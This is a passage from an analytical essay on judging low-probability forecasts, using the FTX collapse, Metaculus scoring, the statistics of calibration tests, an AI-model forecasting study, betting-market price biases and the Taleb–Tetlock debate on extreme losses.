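The forecast for FTX was low but not absurd compared with the base rate. About 9% of crypto exchanges close each year, which implies a chance of about 7% that an exchange closes within nine months. In the 2016 count of closures, customers lost money in 29% to 87% of cases, depending on how the cases with no information turned out. The chance of a closure in which customers lose money is therefore roughly 2% to 6%, before any adjustment for FTX's size or its famous investors.

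The question's score suggests that the crowd had once been more worried. When an event happens, a forecast of p scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p) on Metaculus's scale, so 50% scores 0 and 2% scores −464. The crowd scored −272, the same as a steady forecast of about 7.6% would have. Metaculus averages scores over the time that a question is open, so the crowd may have started well above 2% and come down. It is also possible that part of that time had no crowd forecast and counted as zero.

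At least one person became less worried about FTX before it collapsed. In an online discussion after the collapse, a commenter remembered having predicted a 10% yearly risk that FTX would fail and its investors, but not its customers, would lose everything. The commenter then checked an old prediction log and found a 10% yearly risk of customers losing money, recorded in November 2021 and lowered to 5% in March 2022. The recorded forecast was more impressive than the one the commenter remembered.

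The commenter had considered hacks and bad investments but not fraud. The 5% forecast still gets full credit, because its score depends only on the probability and the outcome. But a forecast made by adding up the chances of every cause someone can think of will usually be too low, because some causes will be missing. If hacks and bad investments together had a 5% chance and fraud added 3%, the total should have been about 8%. A base rate avoids this problem because a count of failed exchanges includes those that failed for reasons nobody had imagined.

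Bankman-Fried had financed the Future Fund, a charity that worked on threats to humanity's survival, and its promised money was lost when FTX collapsed. Tyler Cowen argued that hardly anyone connected with the fund had seen the threat to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be". He therefore doubted that they could foresee much larger and more distant disasters.

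Defenders replied that these are different skills. The writer Scott Alexander compared the criticism to distrusting a climate scientist's models because the scientist had failed to predict a mass shooting nearby. Another defender said the fund's staff had never tried to forecast FTX's collapse, so they had not forecast it badly. The fund had held an open competition for project ideas, and apparently nobody had proposed investigating its donor.

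The second defence concedes a lot, because a group that manages risk has to notice which questions need asking, and this question was already on a public website with 39 forecasts. One critic made a better comparison than the mass shooting. If a climate institute built its headquarters on a flood plain without insurance, people would reasonably trust its judgement less, even if its climate models were sound. FTX's collapse is a fair reason to think less of how the fund managed its own risks, but it is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of its staff's forecasts on pandemics or artificial intelligence.

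### How much one miss can prove

Suppose one forecaster gave FTX a 2% chance of failing and another gave it 10%. FTX's failure was five times as likely under the second forecast, so for an observer who had trusted the two equally beforehand, the odds are now five to one that 10% was the better estimate.

Each survival is also evidence, but only weak evidence, because survival is just 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, times as likely under the 2% forecast as under the 10% forecast. If the same two people had also given 2% and 10% to 19 similar exchanges that survived, those survivals would roughly cancel out the one failure, but almost nobody looks up the forecasts for exchanges that survived.

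Checking whether a forecaster's 2% forecasts are really 2% events takes a much larger set. Suppose the worry is that the true rate is 6%, three times what the forecaster says. A test with 150 independent questions works like this:

1. If the true rate is 2%, about 3 of the 150 events should happen. If it is 6%, about 9 should.
2. The tester decides in advance to reject the forecasts if 7 or more happen. If 2% is right, this will happen by luck only about 3% of the time. With a cut-off of 6, it would happen about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit.
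3. If the true rate is 6%, 7 or more events will happen about 80% of the time, so the test will usually catch the error.

Finer distinctions take far more data. Telling 2% from 3% with the same reliability needs about 1,400 questions.

Financial failures are correlated, so the tester needs even more questions. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 150 questions fall into 10 groups of 15, with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 3.8 and they are worth only about 39 independent questions. The tester would need about 570 questions to make up for this, which would take more than 28 years at 20 suitable questions a year.

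Each bank's loss limits provide 250 forecasts a year, enough to show a problem within months of its starting. But nearly all the breaches occurred during the crisis, so although the data include many bad days, they also cover only one bad period.

### Small probabilities from AI models and betting markets

AI models can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so they might ease the shortage of data. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 on each of six topics, covering January to July 2025. All four models are now well behind the best available.

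On the finance questions, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. When the models could also read up to ten news extracts from before each question opened, their scores improved to between 0.23 and 0.31, and one model, GPT-5, did better than answering 50% every time.

News also misled models. Without news, one model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 index would not be above 6,050 on June 13. After reading about record highs, it reversed its forecast. Recent news swayed the people who answered Shiller's survey too.

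The scores may make the models look worse than they were. Each model answered yes or no and gave a confidence figure, which the researchers treated as the probability of a yes. One model answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, which is hard to explain unless some confident "no" answers were scored as confident "yes" forecasts.

The calibration figures are hard to interpret because the sample is small. Karkar and Chopra grouped the answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which for finance was 0.20 to 0.31 without news and 0.14 to 0.30 with it. But if 25 answers fall evenly into five groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of nearly 0.2 by chance. Twenty-five questions are also too few to test forecasts of rare events, since if 25 events each have a 2% probability, there is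 a 60% chance that none will happen. Making forecasts faster doesn't help, because there are too few collapses to test them against.

Traders in betting markets risk real money, but the price of an unlikely event can still be too high or too low. Suppose a contract costs 3 cents and pays $1 if a bank fails within a year, and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. To bet against the failure, the trader has to put up 97 cents for an expected profit of 2 cents, a return of about 2%. A savings account may pay more, so the price can stay at 3 cents even if every trader thinks it is too high.

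Bets on a true catastrophe have the opposite problem, because the winners may never be paid. A commenter on the widely discussed spring 2026 post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* described a saying among traders that one should always bet against the end of the world, because nobody will be around to collect if it happens. Suppose a disaster has a 4% chance, and in a quarter of those cases the winners never get paid. A contract with a fair price of 4 cents would then be worth only about 3 cents (0.03/0.99).

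Betting prices can understate the risk of a collapse because the firm that holds the bets may fail as well. After FTX collapsed, people discussed whether they could have profited by betting against its token on Binance, but that would have meant trusting their money to another crypto exchange during a crypto panic. Uncorrected option prices, by contrast, tend to overstate the risk of a crash. The same 2-cent price can therefore imply quite different beliefs on a betting site and in the options market.

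In the 2026 post, a forecaster once ranked first on the site Manifold made the broader complaint that charities linked to the effective altruism movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without clear evidence of better decisions. One reader replied that they had used market odds on nuclear war to set thresholds for an evacuation plan. That is a real use, but it depends on the market being accurate at probabilities of a few percent, where accuracy is hardest to check.

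### When the size of the loss matters more

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare disasters, objects that yes-or-no forecasts are scored only on whether an event happened, regardless of how bad it was. In markets, a few extreme losses can outweigh everything else, so he argues that someone can be excellent at yes-or-no forecasts and still go bankrupt.

Two markets might each have a 2% chance of falling by more than 20% next year, with such falls averaging 25% in one and 50% in the other. A 2% forecast is right for both and will get the same score. But in an average fall of this kind, a fund with leverage of 3 would lose 75% of its money in the first market and all of it in the second, where its lenders would lose money too.

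The banks' loss limits show this. When bank 2 in the table of breaches lost more than its limit, the excess averaged more than three times its typical limit. The largest excess was about 38 times the typical limit, but a count of breaches gives that day the same weight as any other breach.

MacKenzie describes an even clearer case. In late 2006, a group of traders at Morgan Stanley correctly expected subprime mortgage securities to default. They bought $2 billion of insurance that would pay out if BBB slices of these securities defaulted. To cover the premiums, they sold at least $16 billion of insurance on the AAA slices of CDOs made up largely of the same kind of BBB slices. The BBB slices defaulted as predicted, but the bank lost about $9 billion.

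The prices show how small the two banks thought the risk was. Morgan Stanley wanted 0.28% a year to take on $2 billion of Merrill Lynch's AAA slices, and Merrill would pay only 0.24%. The deal fell through over a difference of $800,000 a year. A premium of 0.28% a year would cover a total loss about once in 360 years. When Morgan Stanley sold some of its AAA slices the following year, it got 7% of their face value.

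Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, replied to Taleb with two colleagues. They said the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions that resolve quickly, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. In their view, the two approaches complement each other. Forecasters in a tournament try to catch real threats without raising too many false alarms, while Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid a disaster. They also pointed out that deciding how many false alarms to accept requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is. They conceded that it was unclear how much their methods could improve forecasts of rare, extreme events.

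As Taleb argues, a good score on yes-or-no questions does not show that a lender is safe. But Tetlock and his colleagues rightly point out that the lender still needs probabilities, because a rule such as "never lose more than half our money" is useless without a view of how far prices might fall. Forecasters can partly address both points by estimating the chances that a market will drop by more than, for example, 20%, 40% and 60%, which together describe how bad a crash might be. Larger falls are rarer, so it takes more questions to check forecasts of them. Telling a 0.2% risk from a 0.6% one takes about 1,500 independent questions, ten times as many as telling 2% from 6%.
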